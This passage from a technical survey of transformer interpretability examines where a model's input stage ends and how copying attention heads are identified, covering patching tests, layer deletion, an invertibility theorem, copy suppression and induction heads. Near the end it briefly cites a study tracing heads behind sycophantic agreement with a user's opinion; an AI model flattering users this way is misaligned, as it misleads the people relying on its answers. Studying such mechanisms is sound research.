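- *RelayCaching* (2026) compared reused attention values with freshly computed ones. They were most alike in shallow layers, least alike in the middle, and somewhat more alike again in deep layers, much like the curve from the truncation test.

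*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) used gradients to measure how much each position in a ten-word text contributes to the next prediction. In the early layers of four models, including Llama 3 8B, the last two words supplied only 30 to 40% of the total, while in the final layer the last token supplied nearly all of it. The share changes because the useful information is still at the words it came from in the early layers, and by the end attention has moved it to the position that makes the prediction. The low share in the early layers therefore doesn't show that each vector there reflects much of the surrounding text.

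None of this work gives a natural value for $k$. *DARIC* (2026) found that the keys and values of a reused passage deviate most at its start and steadily less after that, as each token has more local text before it. They also deviate more when more preceding text is missing. The error from a window boundary therefore depends on the document's length as well as on $k$.

At much longer distances, the middle layers seem to matter most. In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) limited Qwen3-4B's attention to the first ten tokens and the most recent 2,048 while it read a prompt. They then restored full attention in one of its 36 layers at a time and measured how much better the model predicted the answer. (An automated research system ran the experiments and wrote the paper, with human review.) Layer 15 helped most,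 followed by layers 9, 13 and 21, but layers 1 and 3 were also among the top nine. With full attention in only those nine layers, the model correctly answered 64.6% of questions about long conversations, compared with 54.2% for nine evenly spaced layers and 73.0% for all 36.

As a control, they ranked the layers again on prompts of 1,500 tokens. The order changed, which they took as evidence that the original ranking reflects a need for distant text. But a window of 2,048 tokens removes nothing from prompts that short, so the new scores should be little more than numerical noise, and the control can't rule out that some layers are simply more sensitive to any change in their attention. Still, layers 1 and 3 could only have improved the answers by reading text that the window had hidden, so at least in this model, some very early layers use text thousands of tokens back.

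## Choosing a boundary and why the tests disagree

Several experiments on split words used the same model, Llama 2 7B, but found the finished word at very different depths. Busigin and Pinter ran the patching tests in the table, and Kaplan and colleagues ran the other three. The table numbers layers from 0 and gives Kaplan and colleagues' own numbers in brackets.

| Test | Layer | Property measured |
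|---|---|---|
| Causal patching, two fragments | 2 | The state is enough for later layers to recover the word |
| Causal patching, six fragments | 6 | The same |
| Patchscopes | 4 to 6 (5 to 7) | The model can repeat the word from the state |
| Word/nonword probe | 12 (13) | Words and nonwords have clearly different states |
| Match to the input embedding | 14 (15) | The word's own embedding is the closest one to the state |

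An analyst looking for a word-level boundary in this 32-layer model could cite evidence for anything from layer 2 to layer 14.

### What each test requires of the state

Part of the spread comes from how the researchers picked each layer. The patching figure is the first layer at which the score reaches 80%, while the other three are peaks. Kaplan and colleagues also describe where each curve starts to climb. In the numbering used here, repetition starts to work after layer 2 or 3, words and nonwords separate between layers 1 and 5, and the match to the embedding is already high after layer 7. If these earlier points are used, the tests differ by about five layers instead of twelve. The location of the probe's peak, layer 12, is especially uninformative because the probe's accuracy barely changes from layer 5 to layer 19.

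The remaining disagreement arises mainly because the tests measure different properties. The choice of words doesn't explain it, because the two tests with the furthest-apart results, two-fragment patching and the embedding match, both use single-token words that the researchers split artificially. Context doesn't explain much either, since Kaplan and colleagues found similar trends, with slightly lower rates, when they left out the 100 tokens before each word.

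Patching is the least demanding of the tests. After layer 2, the state at "or" is enough to make the model treat the word as "poor". The state doesn't have to resemble "poor" yet, because later layers can complete the processing.

The word/nonword probe classifies each state by its nearest neighbors, so it works only if the difference between words and nonwords is large. Suppose any two states differ by a length of 10 because they come from different fragments, and a word and a nonword also differ by a length of 1 in an orthogonal direction. The squared distance is then 100 between two words and 101 between a word and a nonword. A state's nearest neighbors would be an almost random mix of words and nonwords, even though a linear probe could separate the two groups perfectly. The nearest-neighbor probe's accuracy may therefore rise some layers after the information first appears.

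Patchscopes requires the state to be in a format that the model can turn into words starting from layer 0. Its success rate falls after layer 6, but the match to the embedding keeps improving until layer 14, so the fall is unlikely to mean that the word has been lost. The embedding match is the test least relevant to later layers, which may never require the state to resemble a row of $W_E$ and could use the word for ten layers before it does.

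Patching is the most relevant of these tests for explaining a later component, because it measures an effect on later computation. But none of the four tests checks whether the state contains *only* the word. They suggest how early a word-level boundary could be, and the analyst still has to find out how much information about the surrounding text the state contains by then.

### Recoverable tokens

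Another possible criterion is whether the original tokens are still recoverable. The input representation would then end at the layer where the model has lost them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, give a strong reason to reject this criterion. They prove that a standard transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different final state at the last token. For any two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and parameters $\theta_T$ after $T$ steps of training,

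$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

with probability one over the random starting values. The argument has three steps.

1. Fix two prompts and let $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$. The parts of the network are real-analytic functions, which means that a power series describes them near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a plane.
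2. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the parameters that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, switch off the layers so that only the embedding and position remain. If they first differ earlier, make one head attend almost entirely to that position and copy what it finds.
3. Random starting values fall on a set of measure zero with probability zero. Gradient descent can bend and stretch the space of parameters, but it can't squash a region that has volume onto a set that has none. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

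The result also covers the full set of states at any earlier layer. If two prompts had identical states at every position after layer 5, all later states would be identical too, including the final one. The argument doesn't depend on the number of layers, so it should also apply to the last token's state alone at any depth after the first attention block.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike at any layer of the models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Some of this increase is expected because the residual stream grows, so it doesn't show that the prompts become easier to tell apart.

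They also recovered prompts exactly. Their algorithm takes the states at all positions of one layer and works from left to right. At each position, it already knows the earlier tokens, so it tries candidate tokens until the model produces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. This is much easier than reading "un" from the state at "appiness", because the algorithm also has the state at "un". Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

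The theorem assumes exact real numbers. A full GPT-2 prompt has 1,024 tokens, each with 50,257 possibilities, so specifying one takes about 16,000 bits. A state of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds only 12,288 bits, so at that precision some full-length prompts must share a state. The prompts that do may all be strings nobody would write, which would explain why tests on real text don't find them. The theorem also covers only states that come from actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers aren't invertible for arbitrary input vectors. For example, the rescaling before each block gives nearly the same result for a vector and its double.

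The more important limit is that information can be recoverable without being linearly readable or used by the model. Suppose changing "un" to "in" moves the state at a later token, a vector of length 10, by 0.001. A search that can run the model on every candidate might detect this, but a linear probe could easily miss it among larger differences, and later layers might barely respond to it. The fading of token identity in names like "Star Wars" is therefore compatible with the theorem if we interpret the fading as a change in format.

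If every prompt has its own state, as the theorem implies, then after the first attention block no state is exactly a function of the current token, the word, or the last $k$ tokens. Any such boundary is an approximation from that point on and is best judged by the size of its error.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Another way to look for the input stage is to find the layers whose removal or reordering does the most damage. Lad and colleagues deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, one at a time, letting the residual stream pass through unchanged. In a separate experiment, they swapped each pair of adjacent layers. On a million tokens from the Pile, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy for the most likely next token. That range evidently excludes the first layer, where both changes were catastrophic in every model. Changing that layer made the predictions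 spread over many tokens instead of settling on a wrong one. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely changed perplexity. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the embedding and depends only on the current token. The claim that it extends the embedding fits the evidence from GPT-2 small that later layers read a token's identity mainly from the first MLP's output. If the first layer converts tokens into a format that all later layers use, deleting it should severely damage the model's predictions.

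The second half is wrong for GPT-2, whose layer 0 contains heads that read other tokens. Those heads also seem to matter. *First Attentions Last* (2025) removed one attention block at a time from the GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and removing the first block raised perplexity far more than removing any later one. This suggests that layer 0 does more than look up the current token, which wouldn't require attention. However, removing the attention output also gives the first MLP an unfamiliar input, which could account for some of the increase.

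Deleting layer 0 may also disrupt attention sinks, which have little to do with reading tokens. Heads with nothing useful to attend to often use the start-of-text token as a sink, putting most of their attention there. In Llama 3 8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at that one token, and no sinks formed at any depth. Deleting layer 0 removes this output too, so heads that normally do nothing would have to attend to ordinary words, which could harm predictions throughout the text. A simple control would be to delete layer 0 everywhere except at the start-of-text token and measure the remaining damage.

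Deleting a layer can also fail to show that it belongs to the input stage. If a layer were essential at one position in ten and irrelevant elsewhere, deleting it would leave about 90% of the top predictions unchanged, well within the range for "robust" layers. Layer 1 of Llama 2 7B could be such a case, because it does much of the joining of word fragments, and common words mostly need no joining. Average robustness after layer 0 is therefore no evidence that the input stage ends there.

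The results also depend on how performance is measured. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Scores based on the probability of each answer greatly understated the damage. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The contrast between a fragile first layer and robust middle layers may be smaller on tasks that require longer outputs.

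### Proposed stages of computation

Lad and colleagues combined these experiments with earlier work to propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | High sensitivity to deletion and swapping, much attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Better probe accuracy, little progress toward the next token |
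| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens, narrowing predictions |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise | Neurons that suppress tokens, larger MLP outputs |

The end of the first stage would be a natural input boundary, but Lad and colleagues caution that the divisions between stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

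Later work supports the idea that layers at different depths do different things, but not these particular divisions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, question some of the evidence for the first stage. Lad and colleagues had found that attention to the previous five tokens falls gradually with depth, but Csordás and colleagues point out that this could mean that later heads read from further away, or only that they spread their attention over more tokens.

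In their own experiments, the clearest break comes in the middle of the network. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at the earlier positions of a math problem and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few at the very top. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the stream at a single token with an average state, one layer at a time. In a basic arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about halfway. If "input stage" means the layers in which the model is still reading the prompt, it would end around layer 16 of 32, later than any layer in the Llama 2 comparison. These results come from a small number of examples, nearly all about math.

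In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) find three phases in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. They trained a tuned lens for each layer and found the directions in which the lens changes the state most. The similarity of these directions between neighboring layers rises in the first phase, levels off in the second and falls in the third. The first phase ends at 19.8% of the network's depth on average. They say this phase takes a nearly fixed number of layers, so deeper models mostly add layers to the middle phase.

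Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen 2.5 14B and found instead that layers at the same *relative* depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. An analyst moving a boundary from a small model to a large one would keep its layer number under the earlier result, but its percentage depth under this one.

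The evidence that the first phase takes a fixed number of layers is weaker than it sounds. If the phase always took 20% of the network, it would grow by 0.2 layers for each layer added. The measured growth was 0.11 in Qwen2.5 and 0.26 in OLMo 2, so only the Qwen2.5 result clearly supports a fixed number. Even in Qwen2.5, going from the 28 layers of the 1.5B model to the 48 of the 14B model adds about two layers to the first phase at the measured rate, compared with four at the 20% rate. A difference of two layers would be easy to miss in the linear maps.

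The first phase may also not be an input stage. Lombardo and colleagues interpret it as the point where the model forms candidates for the next token. The lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction at about 20% of positions at the start of the phase and 35% at its end. Some of these matches may come from the lens itself, since a trained linear map could learn from the raw embedding alone which token tends to follow which. But *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also reports early predictions, with early layers ranking frequent tokens highest and function words settling sooner than content words. Some early layers may therefore be processing the input and preparing the output in the same state. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence is correlational, so it can't separate these two roles.

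### How to choose a boundary

No test finds a single layer where the input ends, so it makes sense to choose the boundary for a particular explanation and measure how well it works. The first step is to name the component to be explained, such as one attention head in layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. The representation at the boundary then has to contain only the information this head reads, which may be less than all the later layers use together.

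The analyst then looks for the narrowest boundary that predicts the head's inputs, starting with one token, then one word, then a window of $k$ tokens. To get the approximate states, the analyst runs the model on the token alone, the word alone, or the last $k$ tokens. The one-token run gives the context-free residual state. Each run should keep the start-of-text token so that attention sinks form as usual, and in a model like GPT-2 the tokens should keep their original position numbers.

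Similar vectors aren't enough, because the head may depend on the small part that differs. The next step is to put the approximate states in place of the true ones and let the model continue. One way to report the result has the same form as Busigin and Pinter's measure of how much of a gap a patch closes:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{approx}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{true}}}$$

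Here $L_{\text{true}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $L_{\text{approx}}$ the loss with the approximate states, and $L_{\text{mean}}$ the loss with the same average state at every position. If these are 3.00, 3.05 and 3.20, the approximation keeps 75% of what the true states contribute. Reporting all three losses is better, because the percentage alone can make a large error look small.

The analyst should replace the states at all positions together, since errors at different positions can interact. Replacing them only in the head's input tests the explanation of that head, while replacing them for the whole layer tests the stronger claim that everything after the boundary can work from the approximation. When only one head receives the new input, the model's loss may hardly change even if the head behaves quite differently, so the analyst should also report how the head's attention and output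 change. For the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, a direct test of attention revealed the weakness of the effective embedding.

An average can also hide failures on a few kinds of text. If an approximation leaves the loss unchanged at 95% of positions and raises it by 1 at the rest, the mean rises by only 0.05. Separate figures for split words, punctuation and rare tokens would reveal these failures.

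The last step is to repeat the analysis with the boundary a few layers earlier and later. For a word-level boundary in Llama 2 7B, the patching results suggest starting after layer 2 for words of two fragments and after layer 6 for longer ones. The drawback of a much deeper boundary is that the state there contains more information from the surrounding sentence. If a conclusion about the head holds with the boundary after layer 2 but not after layer 4, the analyst needs to explain what layers 3 and 4 do before relying on the conclusion.

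## What counts as copying under each boundary

Whether an attention head copies can depend on where the input boundary is drawn. By the usual definition, a head copies a token if attending to that token raises its score as the next token. Applying this definition means comparing the head's input with its effect on the output, so an analyst first has to decide what the input is.

### Reading copying off the weights

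Suppose a head puts all its attention on one token and finds that token's raw embedding there. It multiplies the vector by $W_{OV}$, and the unembedding turns the result into scores. Doing this for the whole vocabulary at once gives the matrix

$$C = W_E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

Each row of $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ (written $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ in papers that store tokens as columns) shows how attending to one token changes the score of every possible next token. The diagonal entry is the change in the token's own score, so a head that copies should have large positive entries on the diagonal.

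Elhage and colleagues summarized the matrix by its eigenvalues instead. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted group of tokens, such as plural nouns, that raise one another's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. That model had no MLPs, so its heads read the embeddings directly and there was no choice of boundary to make.

The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the diagonal, but they can mislead about single tokens. For example, the matrix

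$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Both are positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score.

In a model with MLPs, an analyst who takes the effective embedding as the input uses a different matrix:

$$C_0 = \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

The head's weights are the same in $C$ and $C_0$, but the two matrices can give opposite answers.

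### One head under two boundaries

A hypothetical model has two tokens, A and B, with embeddings $W_E(A) = (1,0)$ and $W_E(B) = (0,1)$. The unembedding is $W_U = W_E^{\top}$, and the head's $W_{OV}$ swaps the two coordinates. If the head reads the raw embedding of A, it writes $(0,1)$, which raises the score of B. If it reads the raw embedding of B, it raises the score of A. According to $C$, then, the head maps each token to the other.

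Now suppose the first MLP has swapped the two vectors, giving $(0,1)$ for A and $(1,0)$ for B. The same head swaps them back, so attending to A raises A's score, and the head counts as copying under $C_0$.

| What the head reads at A | Vector | Added to A's score | Added to B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | A becomes B |
| First MLP's output | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | A copied |
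| Sum of the two | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | No preference |

The last row matters because a real model's residual stream contains both terms. Here their effects cancel out. If the MLP's output were three times as long, the stream at A would be $(1,3)$, and the head would add 3 to A's score and 1 to B's, so on balance it would copy.

In GPT-2 small, deleting the raw embedding after layer 0 barely changed the average loss, so $C_0$ is the better starting point for that model. But this result averages over all later components, so it doesn't show which starting point is better for a particular head. Computing the copying score for each term and for their sum would show whether the choice matters for that head.

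### Heads that copy names

Wang and colleagues tested the Name Mover heads on the whole residual stream after the first MLP, including the raw embedding, which is close to the input in the last row. The heads passed in over 95% of samples. Two other heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, lowered the scores of the names they attended to. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, these "Negative Name Movers" put the name among the top five tokens in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head.

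The states in this test came from full sentences, so they also contain whatever layer 0's attention added from other words. They leave out everything that layers 1 to 8 add before a Name Mover in layer 9 reads the stream. The score therefore shows that the head would copy a name if the state at that name were unchanged since layer 0.

A second check avoids this condition because it uses the real stream, which requires no choice of boundary. Across 500 sentences, each Name Mover's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how far its actual output pointed toward that name's unembedding vector. However, the check covers only one type of sentence.

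### Copying with the sign reversed

The first of the two negative heads is L10H7, whose behavior McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", and the head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next token. They tested this on the weights by computing $C_0$ from the first MLP's output alone. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own score was among the ten that the head lowered most when attending to it, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "that".

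They then looked at pairs of positions in real text where more than 10% of the head's attention from one position went to the other. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. The effective embedding thus accounts reasonably well for what L10H7 writes, though it poorly predicted how strongly the head attends. The two percentages cover different cases, since the first counts every vocabulary item once, while the second gives more weight to common tokens and to those the head favors.

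The other half of copy suppression is that the head attends to the token the model is about to predict. The relevant matrix has one row per predicted token and one column per attended token:

$$W_U^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)^{\top}$$

The 95.72% result comes from this matrix, where a query for "love" matched the key for "love" best. But GPT-2 small ties its embedding and unembedding weights, so the unembedding vector for "love" is also the word's raw embedding. A head that just paired similar vectors, for instance to find earlier copies of the current word, might produce the same diagonal.

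Such a head should do even better when the queries are effective embeddings too, since the query and key for "love" are then the same vector, but L10H7 did much worse. Head 0 in layer 3, which detects repeated tokens, instead matched tokens much better with effective embeddings on both sides. Using the first MLP's output thus separates the word the model has read from the word it is about to predict, which share a vector in $W_E$.

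### What the weights leave out

Results on isolated tokens don't show how much of a head's work on real text they explain. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from L10H7 except copy suppression, in two steps:

1. They split the head's output into the part it reads from each earlier token. They kept only the component of each part that lowers that token's own score.
2. They kept these components only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, as measured with the logit lens. For all other tokens, they used the head's average output.

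They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The share of the head's effect that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where removing the head means replacing its direct effect on the output with an average. The result was 76.9%. The first step alone kept 81.1% and the second alone kept 95.2%.

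This is strong evidence about what the head does, but it is not evidence that the head's input is the effective embedding. The head still read the real residual stream in layer 10, and its attention to the remaining tokens was unchanged. A stricter version recomputed the attention using only the part of the stream along each earlier token's unembedding vector. It recovered just 25%, even with the head's output left intact. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%.

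The 76.9% should also be compared with results for other heads in layers 9 to 11, many of which kept more than 50% of their effect under similar restrictions, although most are not known for suppressing copies. The figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of L10H7's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the average size of the change regardless of direction. L10H7 improves some predictions and worsens almost as many, so errors in both directions can cancel in the 82% figure.

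A copying score also leaves out any output that doesn't point toward a token's unembedding vector, though later heads may use that output. For example, when McDougall and colleagues removed the three Name Movers, later heads partly made up for the loss. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they no longer had a strong prediction to suppress. But when the researchers split up L10H7's attention to names, the part of the Name Movers' output along the name's unembedding vector, which is the only part their copy scores measure, mattered slightly less than the rest.

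Large entries in such matrices may also have no function. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) multiplied out the weights of a one-layer transformer and measured what each product did on the training text. On the direct path from input to output, the token "IN" most strongly promoted "utions", which never followed it in training. Other parts of the model usually outweighed this connection, and when it did affect the predictions, it made them worse. In other cases, the largest products were useful. A row of $C_0$ can similarly contain large entries for tokens that are never plausible at that point. These entries would affect a ranking such as "among the ten most suppressed" without affecting the model's behavior.

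### Is the head or the MLP doing the work?

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used $C_0$ to look for heads that turn a token into the next item of a sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". For eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters, they checked whether attending to a token raised its successor's logit more than that of any other item in the same sequence. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, but none in GPT-2 Large.

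The toy example suggests another explanation, that the first MLP turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and the head merely copies the result. Gould and colleagues used a tuned lens to estimate what GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B would predict from the state after the first MLP. The successor was the top prediction less than 1% of the time, and the predictions were mostly common continuations, such as "time" after "first".

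Second, they trained one linear map from the first MLP's output to the space that the unembedding reads. The map recovered the original token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens it hadn't seen in training. Testing on unseen tokens matters because a map fitted to the seven weekdays could just as easily have learned to return the next day. A map that works across the vocabulary is a general translation from input vectors to output vectors, and under it the MLP's vector for "Monday" still represents "Monday". The step to "Tuesday" therefore happens in the head.

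This also suggests that copying at the effective embedding is better defined as having an OV matrix that does roughly what the general translation does. A head with an identity OV matrix would leave the vector in the input format, so it wouldn't copy at this boundary, although it would copy raw embeddings in a tied model.

The main successor head in Pythia 1.4B is classified as one by its weights, but on real text it also does other things, including some copying. Gould and colleagues measured where it reduced the loss in 128 passages. In one version of the measurement, 33% of the reduction came from predicting successors, 11% from acronyms, 11% from copying earlier tokens and 10% from predicting later items in a sequence.

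Attention patterns are even less reliable for identifying such heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models for the attention pattern expected of successor heads, which is attention to the current item. The top heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE put at least 78% of their attention on the current item. The top candidate in Pythia 1B put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one, although all three models continued the sequences about equally well.

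### Fragments and words

All of these scores use the token as the unit, which doesn't fit L10H7 neatly. In 42% of the pairs from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as the singular of a plural. When the tokenizer had split "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley", attending to "keley" most strongly suppressed the single token for the whole name. In this case the head suppressed the exact word it attended to, but a token-level score records a slight miss.

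At a word-level boundary, the matrix's rows would stand for words and its columns for vocabulary tokens, so it would no longer be square and would have neither a diagonal nor eigenvalues. The row for "unhappiness", for example, would have no matching column. An analyst could use the column for the first fragment, "un", but that would not distinguish copying "unhappiness" from copying "unable". One remedy is to add output vectors for whole words, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they extended the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B. Another is to measure whether a head also helps the model produce the later fragments.

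Feucht, Todd and colleagues took the second approach in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025). They studied induction heads, which help a model repeat a sequence it has seen before. When a token appears again, an ordinary induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's score. If "windowpane" is split into "window", "p" and "ane", the head copies those tokens one at a time. They called this token induction and proposed that other heads, which they called concept induction heads, copy the whole word.

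To find the second kind, they built prompts from a run of random tokens followed by a name or phrase, for example "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeats the random tokens and ends with "w". In a corrupted version, different random tokens replace the first half, so there is no "waxwing" left to copy. The researchers copied one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the final "w", and measured the change in the probability of "ax":

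$$\text{concept score}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{patch } h) - P(c_2)\right]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the phrase. The first token is already in the prompt, so a head that carried only "w" would give little help. The patched head must have brought information about a later part of the word, which then reaches the final position through later attention. For the token score, they used random tokens throughout and measured the very next one:

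$$\text{token score}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\left[P(r_1 \mid \text{patch } h) - P(r_1)\right]$$

The two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated in four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B). The best concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

A head with a high concept score might simply copy several tokens at once, whether or not they form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as large as for real names. But a score based on differences in probability tends to be higher for tokens that were already plausible. Multiplying a token's odds by 2.7 adds about 1.7 percentage points if its probability starts at 1%, but only 0.017 points if it starts at 0.01%.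 Since "ax" is more likely after "w" than a random token is, this could explain part of the gap, and comparing log-odds would be a fairer control. The effects are also small. The strongest concept head in Llama 2 7B, head 1 in layer 14, raised the probability by only 0.11 percentage points on average, though this was about ten times the score of the next head.

The attention patterns offer separate support. When Llama 2 7B was about to repeat "windowpane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", where the assembled word should be. Across all heads, the concept score correlated at 0.44 with attention to a name's last token, and the token score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token. Some heads do both. Head 2 in layer 11 has the third-highest token score but also attends to "ane".

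### Removing each kind of head

The strongest evidence for two routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. They ranked the heads by each score and replaced the outputs of the top $k$ with averages, using 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads, the two rankings had clearly different effects:

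| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translating into English | Little change | Accuracy drops |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |
| Repeating English words | Little change | Little change |

The two kinds of task differed most when the researchers removed about 80 heads, or 8% of the total. In the last row, removing either group alone leaves the copying of English words intact, so an analyst who tested only one group might conclude that it had no part in the task. Removing both together would test whether they are the only two routes.

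With just the top 32 token heads removed, the models often paraphrased text they were supposed to repeat. Llama 2 7B changed "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines" and reordered the rest of the sentence. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single-line expression. The other models also altered the code, but their versions weren't equivalent to the original.

The separation is less clean in other cases. Removing token heads from Pythia 6.9B also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms, and removing concept heads from OLMo 2 7B also hurt repeating random tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of induction may be partly fused in Pythia, which had far less training than the other models. In Llama 2 7B, the contrast was also weaker for single-token words, as expected if the difference depends partly on a word having several fragments.

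### What the concept heads carry

A further experiment shows that concept heads don't copy the spelling of a word. The researchers ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt that asks for a word to be translated from Spanish into Italian, and copied the outputs of its top concept heads into the model's run on a second prompt, which asks for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. If the first word meant "child", the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they copied the outputs of about 80 heads.

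Another group of heads, which help the model identify the task from examples, had the complementary effect in some language pairs. After those heads' outputs were copied from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still output the second prompt's word, but in English.

So "copies the input" describes different behavior depending on the boundary:

| Head attends to | Helps produce | If the input is a token | If the input is a word |
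|---|---|---|---|
| "window" | "window" | Copying | Copying one part |
| "ane" | The rest of "windowpane" after "window" | Mostly not copying | Copying |
| End of the Spanish word for "child" | The Chinese word for "child" | Not copying | Copying only if a word means its sense, not its form |

A low value on the diagonal of $C$ or $C_0$ is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't copy. The head could be a concept head whose effect appears at a different token, or one that depends on later layers to convert the meaning into output tokens.

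### Later work on copying heads

In follow-up work, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, asked what the two groups of heads read from the same hidden state. They added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B and applied the sum to the state at a word's last token:

$$L = \sum_{h} W_{OV}^{h}$$

Another test used analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the closest vector should be Beijing's. Using the transformed states raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The same sum over token heads worked better for changes of word form, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance", which should give "dancing".

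Both kinds of information are thus present at the end of a word, and each group of heads extracts mainly one of them. This complicates a strict word-level boundary, because the token heads would have nothing to copy if the input representation of a word were only its meaning. Either the vector at the boundary must also keep some record of the written form, or later heads must be allowed to read the individual fragments.

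Written form also matters when a model copies repeated items. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that mention the same country twice, using induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama 2 7B. The heads were most sensitive to the order of the countries when two sentences had matching wording.

The number of copying heads in a model depends heavily on the test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head both to attend to the right token in a repeated random sequence and to raise that token's score through its output. Only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed. The test uses the real residual stream, so it doesn't require choosing a boundary, but because it uses random tokens, it would miss heads that copy only whole words. The ten heads that most influenced the model to agree with a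 user's opinion all failed the copying part of the test, although they carried information about the answer the user preferred.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for dropping the copying requirement and identifying induction heads by attention alone. It cites earlier work in which removing heads in order of copying score, lowest first, reduced total copying almost steadily from the first removal. If copying is spread over nearly all heads, any threshold on a copying score is somewhat arbitrary. But an attention test doesn't measure what a head writes, so it could count L10H7 as an induction head. L10H7 also responds to repeated random sequences, but it lowers the score of the token that an induction head would raise.

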